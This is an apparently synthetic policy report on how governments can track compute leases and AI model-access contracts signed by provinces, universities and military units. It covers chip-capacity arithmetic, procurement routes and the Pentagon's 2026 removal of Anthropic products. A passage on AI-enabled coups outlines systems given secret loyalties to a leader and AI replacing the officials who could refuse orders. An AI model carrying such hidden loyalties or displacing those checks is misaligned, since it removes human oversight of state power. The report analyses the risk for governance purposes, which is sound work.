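# Monitoring compute leases and model-access contracts made below the level of national government

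## What is bought, who buys it and what a government may fail to see

An organisation can use advanced AI by renting time on processors in someone else's data centre or by paying to use a model that another company has trained. Public bodies can do both, including those far below the national government, such as provinces, cities, public universities and single units of a large ministry. Monitoring these deals means learning that they exist and then checking what the parties report about them. The subject draws on public procurement, export control and research on "compute", the processing power that AI systems use.

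### Three contracts

A compute lease lets a customer use a provider's AI chips for a fixed term or by the hour. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the best known come from the US company Nvidia. The provider supplies the building, power and hardware. The customer decides what to run, which can be its own model or one it has downloaded. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of compute providers as a point of regulation, attributes the appeal of renting to the large upfront cost of data centres and to economies of scale.

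A cloud contract is broader than a compute lease. It covers storage, software and ordinary computing, and AI chips may be one item among many. A city might sign one for its payroll and email, and two years later somebody in the planning department could start renting GPUs under it without signing a new contract.

Under a model-access agreement, the customer pays for the model. Usually the supplier or a reseller (a company that buys access and sells it on) runs the model on chips the customer never deals with, and bills by user account or by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. Some suppliers will instead install the model on the customer's own systems for a licence fee, in which case the customer runs it and must obtain chips to run it on. Heim and colleagues make a similar distinction. Their term "compute providers" covers companies offering hardware that customers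 can use as they choose, and excludes services built around a ready-made model.

| | Compute lease | Cloud contract | Model-access agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the chips | The provider, or a firm behind it | The provider, or a firm behind it | The supplier or its cloud host; for an installed model, the customer or its own provider |
| Who runs the model | The customer | The customer, or the provider if the contract includes AI services | The supplier or reseller; for an installed model, the customer |
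| What the bill counts | Chips and hours, sometimes with a large prepayment | Many services by use, often under a spending ceiling | Tokens, user accounts or a licence fee |
| What papers result | A lease with chip type, number and term; invoices by the chip-hour | A framework agreement; usage records with chips on one line | Terms of service or a licence; usage totals with no chips in them |

The categories overlap in practice, since a large cloud contract can contain the other two.

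### The buyer and the two governments

A sub-national buyer is a public body below the national government, such as a provincial university that leases 64 chips to train a model for reading X-rays. A unit-level buyer is part of a national body that arranges its own deal, such as an army signals unit that rents chips to search recorded radio traffic without involving the defence ministry's purchasing office. These examples are invented, but the two kinds of buyer do differ in law. A defence ministry can order its signals unit to hand over the contract once it knows the contract exists. A province or a university may have its own budget and legal standing, and in a federal state the national government may have no general right to see their contracts.

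Two governments have an interest in such a deal, and each may lack different information about it. The buyer's government, meaning the national government above the buyer, can question the officials who signed the contract and read their budgets, but it may not know the contract exists. The supplier's government, meaning the one with legal power over the provider or its chips, may have licensed the export of several thousand chips to a data centre in Malaysia and still not know who rents them.

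US export policy left that second gap open for years. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency, had advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Companies based in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but could apparently rent time on them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this to the sudden rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the top importers of such chips. A US rule of November 2026 now restricts such remote access for companies tied to China and certain other countries.

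"The supplier's government" can also mean several governments. According to EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026), the British provider Nscale has made agreements with Tencent, ByteDance and other Chinese technology companies, and Tencent plans to lease about 6,000 Nvidia chips at an Indonesian site. Britain has authority over the company and Indonesia over the building, while the United States claims authority over the chips through its export rules. China, as the buyer's government, can question Tencent. None of these governments automatically has complete records of the deal. If a reseller stands between the provider and the user, the provider's records may name only the reseller.

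### Four questions about any deal

Whether a deal exists, who is behind it, how large it is and what it is for are separate questions, but people tend to assume that finding a contract answers them all. Press coverage of leases is mostly about companies, so the documented examples involve companies rather than provinces or regiments, but the same problem applies to those bodies.

Tom's Hardware's *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion* relays a Financial Times report of a five-year lease in Southeast Asia, under which Tencent would get about 100,000 chips from Oracle. The price reportedly works out at roughly $1.60 per chip per hour, with some 30% paid in advance. Neither company has confirmed the deal or named the chips, and the countries, sites and start date are unknown. Tom's Hardware finds the price low for Nvidia's newer chips and a better fit for the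 H100 generation bought in bulk, but concedes that nobody can identify the hardware from the price. The article also notes that Chinese firms use such capacity especially for training, but that is weak evidence of what Tencent would use this lease for.

Other evidence shows that compute has been sold but not who bought it. In 2025 the Japanese data-centre operator Datasection publicly filed details of a three-year contract for Nvidia's B200 chips at $3.09 per chip per hour, without naming the customer. Oracle's accounts are less detailed. Tom's Hardware cites $67 billion of AI contracts added in one quarter, with no customers named, and a reader cannot identify individual leases from that total.

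Purpose is usually the hardest of the four to establish. A university's press release about flood forecasting may give a name and a purpose but no hint of scale, while an invoice for GPU time shows the scale but not the purpose. Even the provider can only partly determine the purpose. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably tell from billing and basic technical data whether a large job is training a model, but would need direct access to the customer's code and data to learn finer details, such as what data went into the training.

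### How large is a lease?

Two units do most of the work here. A GPU-hour is one AI chip used for one hour, the usual unit of billing. Total processing performance (TPP) is the US export-control measure of a chip's computing power. The technical notes in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) give the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

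MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. This counts as two operations, so the formula multiplies by 2. Bit length is the size of the input numbers in bits. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Where a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts. BIS still uses TPP, and a January rule (BIS, 2026) includes a TPP of 21,000 among the limits for case-by-case review of chip exports to China.

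The TPP formula is easy to misapply to Nvidia's H100. The company's datasheet lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but an asterisk marks this as the rate with sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in the data. TPP uses the dense rate, which is half as high, about 989 trillion. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800 (National Law Review gives 15,832). Using the sparse rate would double the result.

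Now suppose that a unit leases 256 H100s for 90 days.

- **Capacity:** 256 × 15,832 ≈ 4.05 million TPP.
- **Billing:** 256 chips × 90 days × 24 hours = 552,960 GPU-hours.
- **Work done:** 552,960 hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion operations × 0.40 ≈ 8 × 10²³ operations.

Tom's Hardware cites about $2.80 per GPU-hour for H100s on one-year contracts in August 2026. At that rate the lease costs around $1.5 million, though the price for a 90-day term could well differ.

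The 0.40 is utilisation, the share of the chip's peak arithmetic that goes into the model's own calculations. It is an assumption and it deserves some suspicion. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of how it trained its Llama 3 models, reports 38% to 43% on H100s. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering training data, reports 56% on the same chip. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives only 18% to 21%, on Nvidia's newer B300. Across that whole spread the example lease would yield between about 3.5 × 10²³ and 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations. (Oracle's reported "GPU utilization" of 97.9% must be something else, presumably the share of its chips that customers have rented or keep busy.)

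TPP and GPU-hours can give conflicting measures of a deal's size. Renting 23,040 H100s for one day uses the same number of GPU-hours as the example but has ninety times the TPP. Chip type also matters as much as chip count. National Law Review puts the B300 at 54,000 TPP, so 256 B300s would total 13.8 million. The November 2026 rule applies above 12 million TPP, a threshold crossed by 758 H100s but only 223 B300s. A declaration of "256 chips" that omits the chip model therefore does not show how large the deal is.

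### Below every threshold

Legislators who regulate AI by compute mostly count the operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's frontier AI law, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) describes a January 2025 US federal export rule that also used 10²⁶, for models whose developers keep the trained parameters private. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said a few months later that it would not enforce that rule, and the November 2026 rule removed the control, according to a summary in National Law Review (2026).

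The example lease falls short of 10²⁵ by a factor of nearly 13, and of 10²⁶ by a factor of about 127. Better engineering would not close the gap, because even at an impossible 100% utilisation the chips would reach only a fifth of 10²⁵ in 90 days. To reach 10²⁵ at 40% utilisation, the unit would have to keep the chips for a little over three years, or lease about 3,250 of them for the same 90 days. The lease could not train a model anywhere near the frontier, but it would cover 35 runs the size of the main run in *Deep Ignorance*, which took about 15,632 GPU-hours.

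The unit could run a model that somebody else had trained, and the thresholds offer little protection against this. Meta used up to 16,000 H100s to train the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, and then published those parameters for others to download. Running the model takes far fewer chips. Stored at 8 bits each, the parameters fill about 405 gigabytes, so they fit on one server with eight H100s, which has 640 gigabytes of memory. The example lease amounts to 32 such servers, so the unit could run 32 copies at once.

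*Beam Model Technical Report* counts six operations per parameter for each token in training, and the usual rule of thumb for running a model is two. On that basis, 8 × 10²³ operations would cover about a trillion tokens. Real systems process fewer because their chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. If the unit managed a quarter of that figure, it would still process over 2.5 billion tokens a day, or more than two million documents of a thousand tokens each. This estimate is rough, and a particular installation could process far more or far less. Even so, this capacity could allow the signals unit to go through transcripts of all its recordings instead of only sampling them.

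Companies already seek to lease chips for serving models to users. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot held talks about clusters of 8,000 or more Nvidia chips in Europe for this purpose. Moonshot needs that many because it serves the public. A military unit or a provincial police force may have only a few hundred users, and 256 chips could meet much of their demand. Under a reporting duty that began at 10²⁵ training operations, neither would have anything to report, whatever it did with the model. If either bought model access instead, there would be no chip lease to find.

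## The case for central knowledge of these deals and the case against it

A government can miss a deal without anything having gone wrong. Provinces buy ambulances and universities buy microscopes without telling the foreign ministry, and few people mind. The argument for treating compute and model access differently has three premises:

1. Compute and capable models let a small body do work that once needed many people.
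2. Such a body may exceed its mandate or break a commitment that its state has made.
3. A government can neither correct nor answer for conduct it does not know about.

If all three hold, somebody at the centre should know which deals exist, who is behind them and roughly how large they are. Deciding who that should be is harder.

### Fewer people, fewer objectors

The hypothetical signals unit with 256 rented chips could process more than two million short documents a day with a downloaded model. A person who needs three minutes for each would finish 160 in an eight-hour day, so the same reading would take about 12,500 people. This comparison overstates the model's advantage, because models misread things and people still have to act on what they find. But even if the estimate is ten times too high, the reading would take 1,250 people, and few signals units could spare that many.

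Those readers would also have been a check on the unit. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) points out that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. AI systems that could do their jobs would end that dependence. The paper describes three ways this could lead to a coup. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to him personally. The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that an army later deploys. Or a few insiders could keep exclusive access to superhuman abilities in fields such as cyberattack, weapons design and strategy.

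One of their remedies is for AI developers to disclose their models' capabilities and their use of compute to several independent parties, including more than one branch of government. This would make it harder for a small group to hold a powerful capability in secret. Another is for developers to share access to strong systems more widely.

This only partly supports the premise. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are mainly worried about AI more capable than human experts in the hands of people who already lead a state, an army or a frontier AI company. A provincial police force with eight servers is not going to overthrow a government. But the same mechanism still applies, because when five people with a lease can do a task that once needed a thousand, the number of participants who might object falls from a thousand to five.

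### Mandates and promises

There is little evidence that small bodies misuse rented compute, and there seems to be no public count of such cases. Misuse could still happen without bad intent, as a project moves away from its original purpose. A police force might rent chips to index old case files and later use them to match faces in a city where the law forbids it. A university might give its spare computing time to a research partner that is under sanctions.

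Australia has come closest to testing central knowledge of such deals, though its scheme covers a different kind. Since December 2020 its states, territories, local governments and public universities have had to notify the foreign minister of certain arrangements with foreign governments, and with foreign universities that lack institutional autonomy. The minister can cancel an arrangement that conflicts with foreign policy, as the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Foreign Arrangements Scheme Annual Report 2025* (2026) explains. The minister first used this power to cancel the state of Victoria's agreement to take part in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme.

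So regional governments do sometimes make commitments that conflict with national policy. But Victoria's agreement was already public and controversial when it was cancelled, which makes it poor evidence about hidden deals. The scheme would also not cover an ordinary chip lease, because the supplier is a company.

### Who answers for a unit

International law is fairly clear about who is responsible when a unit or a province breaks a state's promise. The United Nations' *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) gives the text of the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted that year. The Articles are not a treaty, but lawyers generally regard them as stating customary law, which binds states even without a treaty.

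Under Article 4 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the conduct of any state organ counts as an act of the state, whatever the organ's rank and whether it belongs to the central government or to a territorial unit. Under Article 7, this holds even when the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions, as long as it acts in its official capacity.

Tribunals had reached the same position long before. In 1929 a French-Mexican claims commission considered the case of a Frenchman named Caire. Two Mexican officers had tried to extort money from him, then taken him to their barracks and shot him. The commission held Mexico responsible, even assuming that superiors had countermanded the order, because the officers had used their status and the means it gave them. Much the same reasoning applies to an officer who, against orders, rents GPUs on his unit's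 account to search intercepted calls. The state would not be responsible if he rented them at home, with his own card, for personal use.

In another case the same commission held that a federal state answers for its member states even where the constitution denies the central government any control over them. Spain had defended a strict rule in 1898 on the practical ground that, without one, a foreign government could rarely prove whether an official had acted on orders. One could add that if a government could avoid responsibility by not knowing what its signals unit did, it would have a good reason not to find out.

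These rules give only limited support to the case for central registers. Signing a lease may be an act of the state, but it is wrongful only if it breaches an obligation. No general treaty limits how many chips a province may rent, so the obligation has to come from another source, such as a UN sanctions resolution or a human-rights treaty that restricts surveillance. A public university may not count as a state organ. Under Article 5, the state is responsible for a separate body only when the law gives that body governmental authority and the body is exercising it, so the state would probably not be responsible for a university's lease for flood forecasting. A state is responsible for what its organs do even when it does not know about it, which gives it a reason to find out, but the Articles impose no general duty to keep a register.

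Even if a national government knows about a province's lease, it may lack the power or the will to do anything about it. In March 1999 the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to prevent Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German national, while a case was pending. It also told the US government to pass the order to Arizona's governor. The government did so, and Arizona executed LaGrand the same day. The court later held that merely forwarding the order had not been enough.

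### If the centre is the threat

*AI-Enabled Coups* complicates the case for a central register, because many of the plotters it describes are already in central government. If a president had lost an election and meant to stay in office, the country would be safer if he had no complete list of compute leases, because he could use it to identify which governors could keep their own systems running, which universities could check the vote count independently, and which suppliers to threaten first.

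One answer is to keep the information away from the president. A national audit office, a court or a parliamentary committee with opposition members could hold the records, and the president's office would have to file its own deals too. This fits the recommendation to inform several independent parties, and it would expose a plot at the top of national government as readily as one in a province. But limits on who may read the register would offer very little protection if those institutions weren't independent, as when the president picks the auditor and jails the opposition.

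### From notice to veto

Supporters of regional autonomy worry instead that a duty to notify tends to come with a power to forbid, as it did in Australia. A state there needs the minister's approval before negotiating with a foreign national government and again before signing an agreement, although approval is automatic if the minister does not respond within 30 days.

AUSPUBLAW's *The Australia's Foreign Relations Act and the international dealings* (2021) notes that the law applies to any written arrangement on any subject, even a non-binding one, and does not provide for review of decisions made under it. WALGA's *PJCIS review of Foreign Relations Amendment Bill 2026*, a notice for local councils in Western Australia, describes a bill that would go further by excluding from merits review the advice that ASIO, the domestic security service, gives the minister under the law, and by limiting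 court challenges. If a similar law covered compute, a province that honestly declared a lease could lose it because of advice it had no proper chance to contest.

This objection is strong against a central veto but weaker against a requirement to notify the central government. A country could require provinces to report a lease within, say, 60 days of signing it, and leave the central government to challenge in court any lease it thinks unlawful. The central government answers to other countries for what provinces do, so it has a fair claim to be told about leases, though a weaker claim to decide whether they go ahead.

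Some constitutions may rule out even compulsory notice. The central government would then have to negotiate an exchange of information with its provinces. It could also seek a federal clause in its treaties, which would limit what it promises on the provinces' behalf. Other governments may not like such clauses, but they would at least know the limits of what had been promised.

### Thirteen thousand filings

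The most damaging objection may be that central review rarely stops or changes a deal. The Australian register held 12,941 arrangements at the end of 2025. Over the life of the scheme, the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade counts 599 ministerial decisions, including 595 approvals, four decisions that cancelled or varied an existing arrangement, and no refusals.

Future Campus' *More trust for unis to manage their own foreign affairs* reports that public universities accounted for 11,800 of the agreements and thought the government did not need to know about most of them. Some universities told Rosemary Huxtable, who led an independent review of the scheme, that the layers of scrutiny kept responsible staff from dealing with the substance and increased the risk. In its submission, the Victorian Government (2025) asked for an exemption for high-volume, low-risk arrangements.

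Four interventions in 12,941 filings is one in about 3,235. If each filing cost $500 in staff time, which is an invented figure, each intervention would cost about $1.6 million. That would be worth paying to stop an unlawful surveillance programme, but not to stop a student exchange. If the government could exempt nine filings in ten without missing a harmful one, the cost per intervention would fall to about $160,000.

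Counting interventions probably understates the benefit. A university that expects awkward questions may drop a dubious partner before there is anything to file, and that decision won't appear in the statistics. The Strategist's *Australia's Foreign Arrangements Scheme* defends the scheme as one of several tools for disrupting espionage early, but concedes that it was never a complete solution. Huxtable's review found it effective at making arrangements visible. The government accepted all 23 of her recommendations, according to the Minister for Foreign Affairs' *Response to the independent review of the Foreign Arrangements Scheme* (2025), and plans to concentrate on high-risk arrangements and ask for less information about the others.

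Doing the same for compute would be harder, because size is a poor guide to risk. The same 256 chips could train a model to read X-rays or search a city's phone calls. Sorting by buyer would make more sense. Police forces, armed forces and intelligence services would report every lease, while hospitals and universities would report only large leases and changes of user or purpose. Most bodies would then file almost nothing. However, a police force could evade the rule by secretly using a hospital's chips.

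### Four cases

The first case is a province that rents chips so that its hospitals can run a model on patients' scans. All three premises apply, but only weakly. The model may do the work of many radiologists, but the hospitals are acting within their mandate. Few foreign commitments are at risk, perhaps a data-protection agreement if the servers are abroad. The provincial auditor and the health-data regulator should have a copy of the contract. The national government needs only an annual total that includes the contract, unless the province transfers the chips to another user, such as its police. In that case, the province should file again.

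The case for central knowledge is stronger when the buyer of storage and AI abroad is an intelligence unit rather than a regional government. The best-known example is Israel's Unit 8200, which stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud in Europe. Such a unit has no regional autonomy to defend, its work can easily conflict with its state's human-rights commitments, and under Article 7 the state is responsible for what the unit does even if it disobeys orders.

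Publishing the contract could expose operations, so only a few people should see it. The defence minister is an obvious choice but cannot be the only one, because the minister may have approved what needs correcting. The unit should also send the same record directly to an inspector-general or a parliamentary intelligence committee. The government of the country hosting the servers has an interest too, since its law may apply to the data, but it will usually have to get its information from the provider.

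The argument for central knowledge fails when an elected regional government sits under an authoritarian centre. Suppose the region rents chips to transcribe testimony from people whom the national police have detained. The Articles still make the centre answerable for the region's conduct, but the centre would treat the project as misconduct, shut it down and find the witnesses. In this case, the regional parliament and a regional auditor should hold the information. The supplier needs to know its customer, and the supplier's government may have reason to ask about the deal, but neither should routinely pass the details to the capital.

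Any region that dislikes its national government can call it authoritarian, and a foreign government that withholds information about these deals from a state it officially recognises is making a political judgement about that state. An elected regional government can also abuse its own residents, which is why the regional auditor matters.

When an armed movement runs a region outside the government's control, the state is generally not responsible for the movement's acts unless the government was negligent in dealing with the revolt. If the movement takes over the country or founds a new state, Article 10 makes the resulting state responsible for the movement's earlier acts. A foreign patron that pays for the lease is not automatically responsible for how the region uses it. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice found that even heavy American subsidies did not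 make the contra rebels' acts those of the United States. That would have required the United States to have effective control over the operations in question.

The central government therefore bears little responsibility for these deals and cannot correct any problems, though it has an obvious military interest in the list of deals. The supplier and its government most need to know, because the supplier can cut off the service and its government can order it to. They have good reason to warn the central government, or a UN sanctions committee where one exists, if the chips are used to guide drones. But if the chips are used to run the region's clinics, disclosing the servers' location could get people killed.

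## How public bodies buy compute and AI without a central record

Deciding who should know about a deal is of little use if nobody can collect the information. Nearly every purchase of compute or AI leaves a record, such as a card statement or a line on a software invoice. But the record usually stays in the office that paid, and it may not mention AI.

### Eight routes and their paperwork

| Route | Record it leaves | Who usually holds the record |
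|---|---|---|
| Purchase below the tender threshold | Order and invoice, sometimes a quote | The buying office; above a certain value, a central database too |
| Government purchase card | Card statement with the merchant's name | The cardholder, the approving manager and the bank |
| Free trial or pilot | User account and accepted terms of service | The employee and the supplier |
| Feature added to software already owned | Release note or changed terms | The supplier, and any customer who reads the notice |
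| Reseller | Order in the reseller's name | The buying office and the reseller |
| Framework contract | Central agreement, separate orders, pooled bills | The central purchasing body for the agreement, each office for its own use |
| Research agreement | Grant or collaboration agreement | The research office |
| Classified contract | Full contract file | Staff with the right clearance |

Governments let officials make small purchases without a tender because a tender for one printer could cost more than the printer. US federal agencies work with two main limits. Below the micro-purchase threshold, which has been $15,000 since October 2025, an official can usually buy without comparing offers and pay with a government card. Between that and the simplified acquisition threshold of $350,000, agencies can use simpler procedures than a full tender. Agencies must report contracts above $15,000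 to a central database, but they do not have to report ordinary card purchases below that amount. The rules forbid splitting a purchase to stay under a limit.

At $2.80 per H100 GPU-hour, the one-year contract price used earlier, $15,000 buys about 5,400 GPU-hours. That would run an eight-chip server, enough for the largest Llama 3 model, for four weeks, or less at the higher prices of short rentals. A small office could therefore run a capable model for a few weeks using only a purchase card. A lease the size of the signals unit's, at $1.5 million, is a hundred times the card limit and would normally need a contract that somebody has to report.

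In England, the full tender rules start at lower contract values. Since January 2026, the thresholds have been £135,018 for central government bodies and £207,720 for councils, including VAT. Under the Procurement Act 2023, central bodies must also publish a notice after signing most contracts worth £12,000 or more, and councils must do so from £30,000. So an English council that rents £40,000 of GPU time doesn't have to run a full tender but still has to publish a notice. The US limits apply only to federal agencies, and American states and cities set their own.

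Price limits do not apply to free trials. An employee can open an account, accept the supplier's terms and start uploading documents, and the purchasing office may not learn of it until someone wants to pay for the full version.

Software that a public body already owns can also gain AI functions without a purchase. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal spending for Congress, and GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) describes such a case at the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's shared purchasing. When GSA bought a program for tracking building maintenance, it also got a customer-service chatbot, which the vendor had offered as an extra without being asked.

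GSA has since written a contract clause on data protection and security for large language models, the kind of model behind most chatbots. The clause applies to tenders issued from 19 October 2026. According to Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026), it covers a purchase only if the language model is a material feature, not an incidental function. It might well not cover the maintenance chatbot.

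Under a framework contract, a central body sets prices and terms once, and many offices order under that contract. GSA's Federal Supply Schedule, a catalogue of preapproved vendors, works this way. In August 2025 GSA also reported government-wide agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The central body knows the supplier and the price, and perhaps the total ordered, but may know little about what each office does with the service. If fifty teams share a cloud account, their ministry may get one monthly bill, which it can break down by project only if staff have labelled their projects.

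Buyers use frameworks partly for speed, but they can lose some control by doing so. Officials at FEMA, the federal disaster agency, told GAO that they placed an order under an existing contract because a new one would have made them miss key deadlines. They then found that they could not require the vendor to test the system after the award.

When a public body buys through a reseller, the order may name only the reseller and a bundle of licences, so an auditor who searches the accounts for the AI company's name would find nothing.

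Public bodies can get compute through research agreements, without a purchase order. A cloud company might give a university laboratory $50,000 of computing credits, and the research office would file the agreement with its grants. Defence bodies have more formal versions, such as the "other transaction agreements" that the US Defense Department can sign for research and prototypes, which mostly fall outside the federal purchasing rules. In July 2025 the department signed them with four leading AI companies, with ceilings of $200 million each. The Air Force used a different kind of agreement, with the Wright Brothers Institute, to support development of a chatbot similar to ChatGPT. GAO accepts that such agreements offer flexibility but has warned that other transaction agreements risk weaker accountability and transparency.

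Classified contracts are often the best documented, because officials must approve both the supplier and the system, but few people are allowed to read the files. A defence minister could know every detail of a classified lease while the parliament that funded it knows only a budget total.

### What city officials could see

*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) examines how these routes work in practice. Between December 2023 and June 2024, the researchers interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities for 60 to 90 minutes each. Most interviewees worked in IT or innovation departments. The researchers started with contacts in four cities, who introduced them to people in three more. They coded the transcripts by theme and read the cities' purchasing handbooks and AI policies where they could get them.

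They conclude that cities most often acquire AI outside the formal tender process. Staff used purchasing cards, free subscriptions, donated tools and "piggyback" contracts, in which a city adopts a contract that another government has negotiated. Palantir, a data-analysis company, donated its predictive-policing software to New Orleans. In another city, a trial of generative AI cost $5.

How much the IT department knew depended heavily on local rules. Adrian (the researchers used pseudonyms) worked in a city where the police and the schools could buy technology without consulting IT. Adrian's department struggled to learn about purchases below the city's limit before they happened. In one case, an employee had used a free transcription tool whose supplier could have collected residents' information and used it to improve its models.

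Mari's city centrally reviewed everything that involved a supplier, including donations, because even those came with a contract. Hana's city had built its AI review into an online purchasing system that staff had used for years, and she was fairly confident that it would catch any AI system. Few of the other cities had anything so centralised. These two cities suggest that a local government can keep track of AI purchases if it requires staff to use one channel, although nobody checked whether Hana's system had missed any tools.

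AI features added to existing software caused trouble even for cities that noticed them. Several employees said they had struggled to switch off new functions in software their city depended on. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uneasy about the AI notetaker. A review at the time of purchase can't assess AI features that are added later.

The finding that cities "most often" avoid a formal tender is a generalisation from interviews, as Johnson and colleagues did not count purchases. Ten of the 19 interviewees worked in cities of more than 500,000 people, and the researchers acknowledge that large cities are unlikely to represent most local governments. Smaller cities have fewer staff to run reviews, so they may well notice fewer purchases. The study also covers AI tools in general, with little on renting chips, though a card that pays for a chatbot subscription can also pay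 for an hour on a GPU.

### What auditors found at the Defense Department

In 2022, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that the Defense Department's baseline inventory of AI activities had several limitations, including that it left out classified work. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) noted that the department had issued no department-wide guidance on buying AI, although parts of the department were already using it.

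For its April 2026 report, GAO chose four cases for closer study from a classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities at the department. Having such a list looks like progress since 2022, but GAO's use of it does not establish whether it is complete. For civilian agencies, GAO started from published inventories, and in one case agency leaders suggested a recent system that was not on the public list.

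GAO examined 13 AI acquisitions across four agencies, covering 44 contracts and agreements. None of the agencies, including the Defense Department, was systematically collecting lessons from what it had bought, and officials said their policies did not require it. If one unit learns after signing that it should have demanded testing rights or control of its data, the next unit may make the same mistake. All four agencies agreed to change their policies.

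Records of cloud spending are also hard to interpret. GAO put the Defense Department's cloud contracts at about $3 billion in fiscal year 2022. For the same year, the department reported about $1.1 billion for cloud services and for moving systems to the cloud, according to HSToday, a security news site summarising another GAO report. Both figures may be right, because the smaller one covers only planned spending on unclassified IT, while the larger one counts money committed through contracts. Neither shows how much the department spent on rented AI chips.

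The problem extends beyond defence. GAO's *Cloud Computing* (June 2026) lists tracking cloud costs among the difficulties agencies face, because it requires them to change how they manage IT from day to day. FedScoop's *Outdated, conflicting guidance causes cloud procurement problems, watchdog says* reports that annual federal spending on cloud contracts has grown from $2.3 billion to over $10 billion in about a decade, and that past procurement data is imprecise.

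### The order to remove Anthropic's products

In 2026 the Pentagon set out to find and remove every use of one AI company's products in its own systems and in its contractors' defence work. This amounted to an unplanned test of how much the Pentagon knew about what it had bought.

The military had an agreement worth up to $200 million with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The company had loosened its terms for national-security customers but still prohibited use for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Defense Department (now called the Department of War), ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused on 26 February, and on 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a significant supply-chain risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)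 takes this sequence of events from a later court opinion.

The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out, and that existing rules prohibited the uses Anthropic feared. Anthropic said its two limits protected American values. It sued, arguing that the government was punishing it for protected speech.

On 6 March, Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, told senior leaders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that only she could grant exemptions. To get one, a unit had to show that it needed Claude for mission-critical work directly supporting national-security operations, had no viable alternative, and had a plan to reduce the risk. *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down,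 memo says* (Alper, 2026) adds that contracting officers had 30 days to notify contractors, who had to certify full compliance by the end of the 180 days.

The 180 days would have ended on 2 September. But Davies signed a nearly identical memo on 2 April, which restarted the count and moved the deadline to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026), which drew on copies of the documents. The Air Force issued its own order, less than a page long, on 21 May. On 9 July the Air Force Research Laboratory asked its contractors in writing to search all their systems for Anthropic products, report back by 1 August and remove the products by 1 September.

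The Air Force took 49 days to pass on the April memo, and the laboratory's July letter went out 98 days after the memo. By the time the contractors' reports were due, 121 of the 180 days had passed. Some contractors had received earlier notices, so the letter may have been partly a reminder, but the original plan allowed only 30 days to notify all the contractors.

The Pentagon's slowness is weak evidence that it did not know what it had. Large organisations pass on orders slowly even when they know where everything is, and the lawsuits may have made officials cautious. The laboratory's request is better evidence, because it asked contractors to search for their own uses and report them through an online form. If the laboratory had held a complete list, it could have sent each contractor the relevant entries to confirm.

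Contractors couldn't easily do this either. A contractor may use software whose maker relies on another company that sends text to Claude. Franklin Turner, a government-contracts lawyer whom Alper quotes, said most vendors would struggle to certify that they had removed Anthropic from their whole supply chain, and cited open-source code as one difficulty. *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* (2026), from the law firm Taft, advises contractors to look for Claude inside other companies' tools as well as in their own subscriptions.

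This makes the order harder to carry out than a search for leases and contracts. With a register of model-access agreements, the Pentagon could have found its direct deals with Anthropic, and probably those made through declared resellers. But a model used three suppliers down would not have appeared in the register unless each supplier had to declare what its product used.

Direct deals were easier to handle. After President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, GSA ended its government-wide agreement with Anthropic and removed the company from the Federal Supply Schedule. This closed a central route for new orders but did not identify where agencies had already built Claude into their work.

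Anthropic's models may also have been easier to trace on classified systems, where officials control what gets installed. CBS News reported in March that Anthropic was then the only AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems, so officials had only one supplier to look for. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported on 11 September that the department was close to finishing the move on those systems.

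Neither the Pentagon nor the Air Force appears to have published what the searches found. There are no public figures for how many units or contractors used Claude, how many discovered uses they had not known about, or how many exemptions Davies granted. Outsiders cannot tell whether the contractors' reports gave the department its first broad picture of where one company's models were in use or were full of gaps.

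### Two rulings and an open petition

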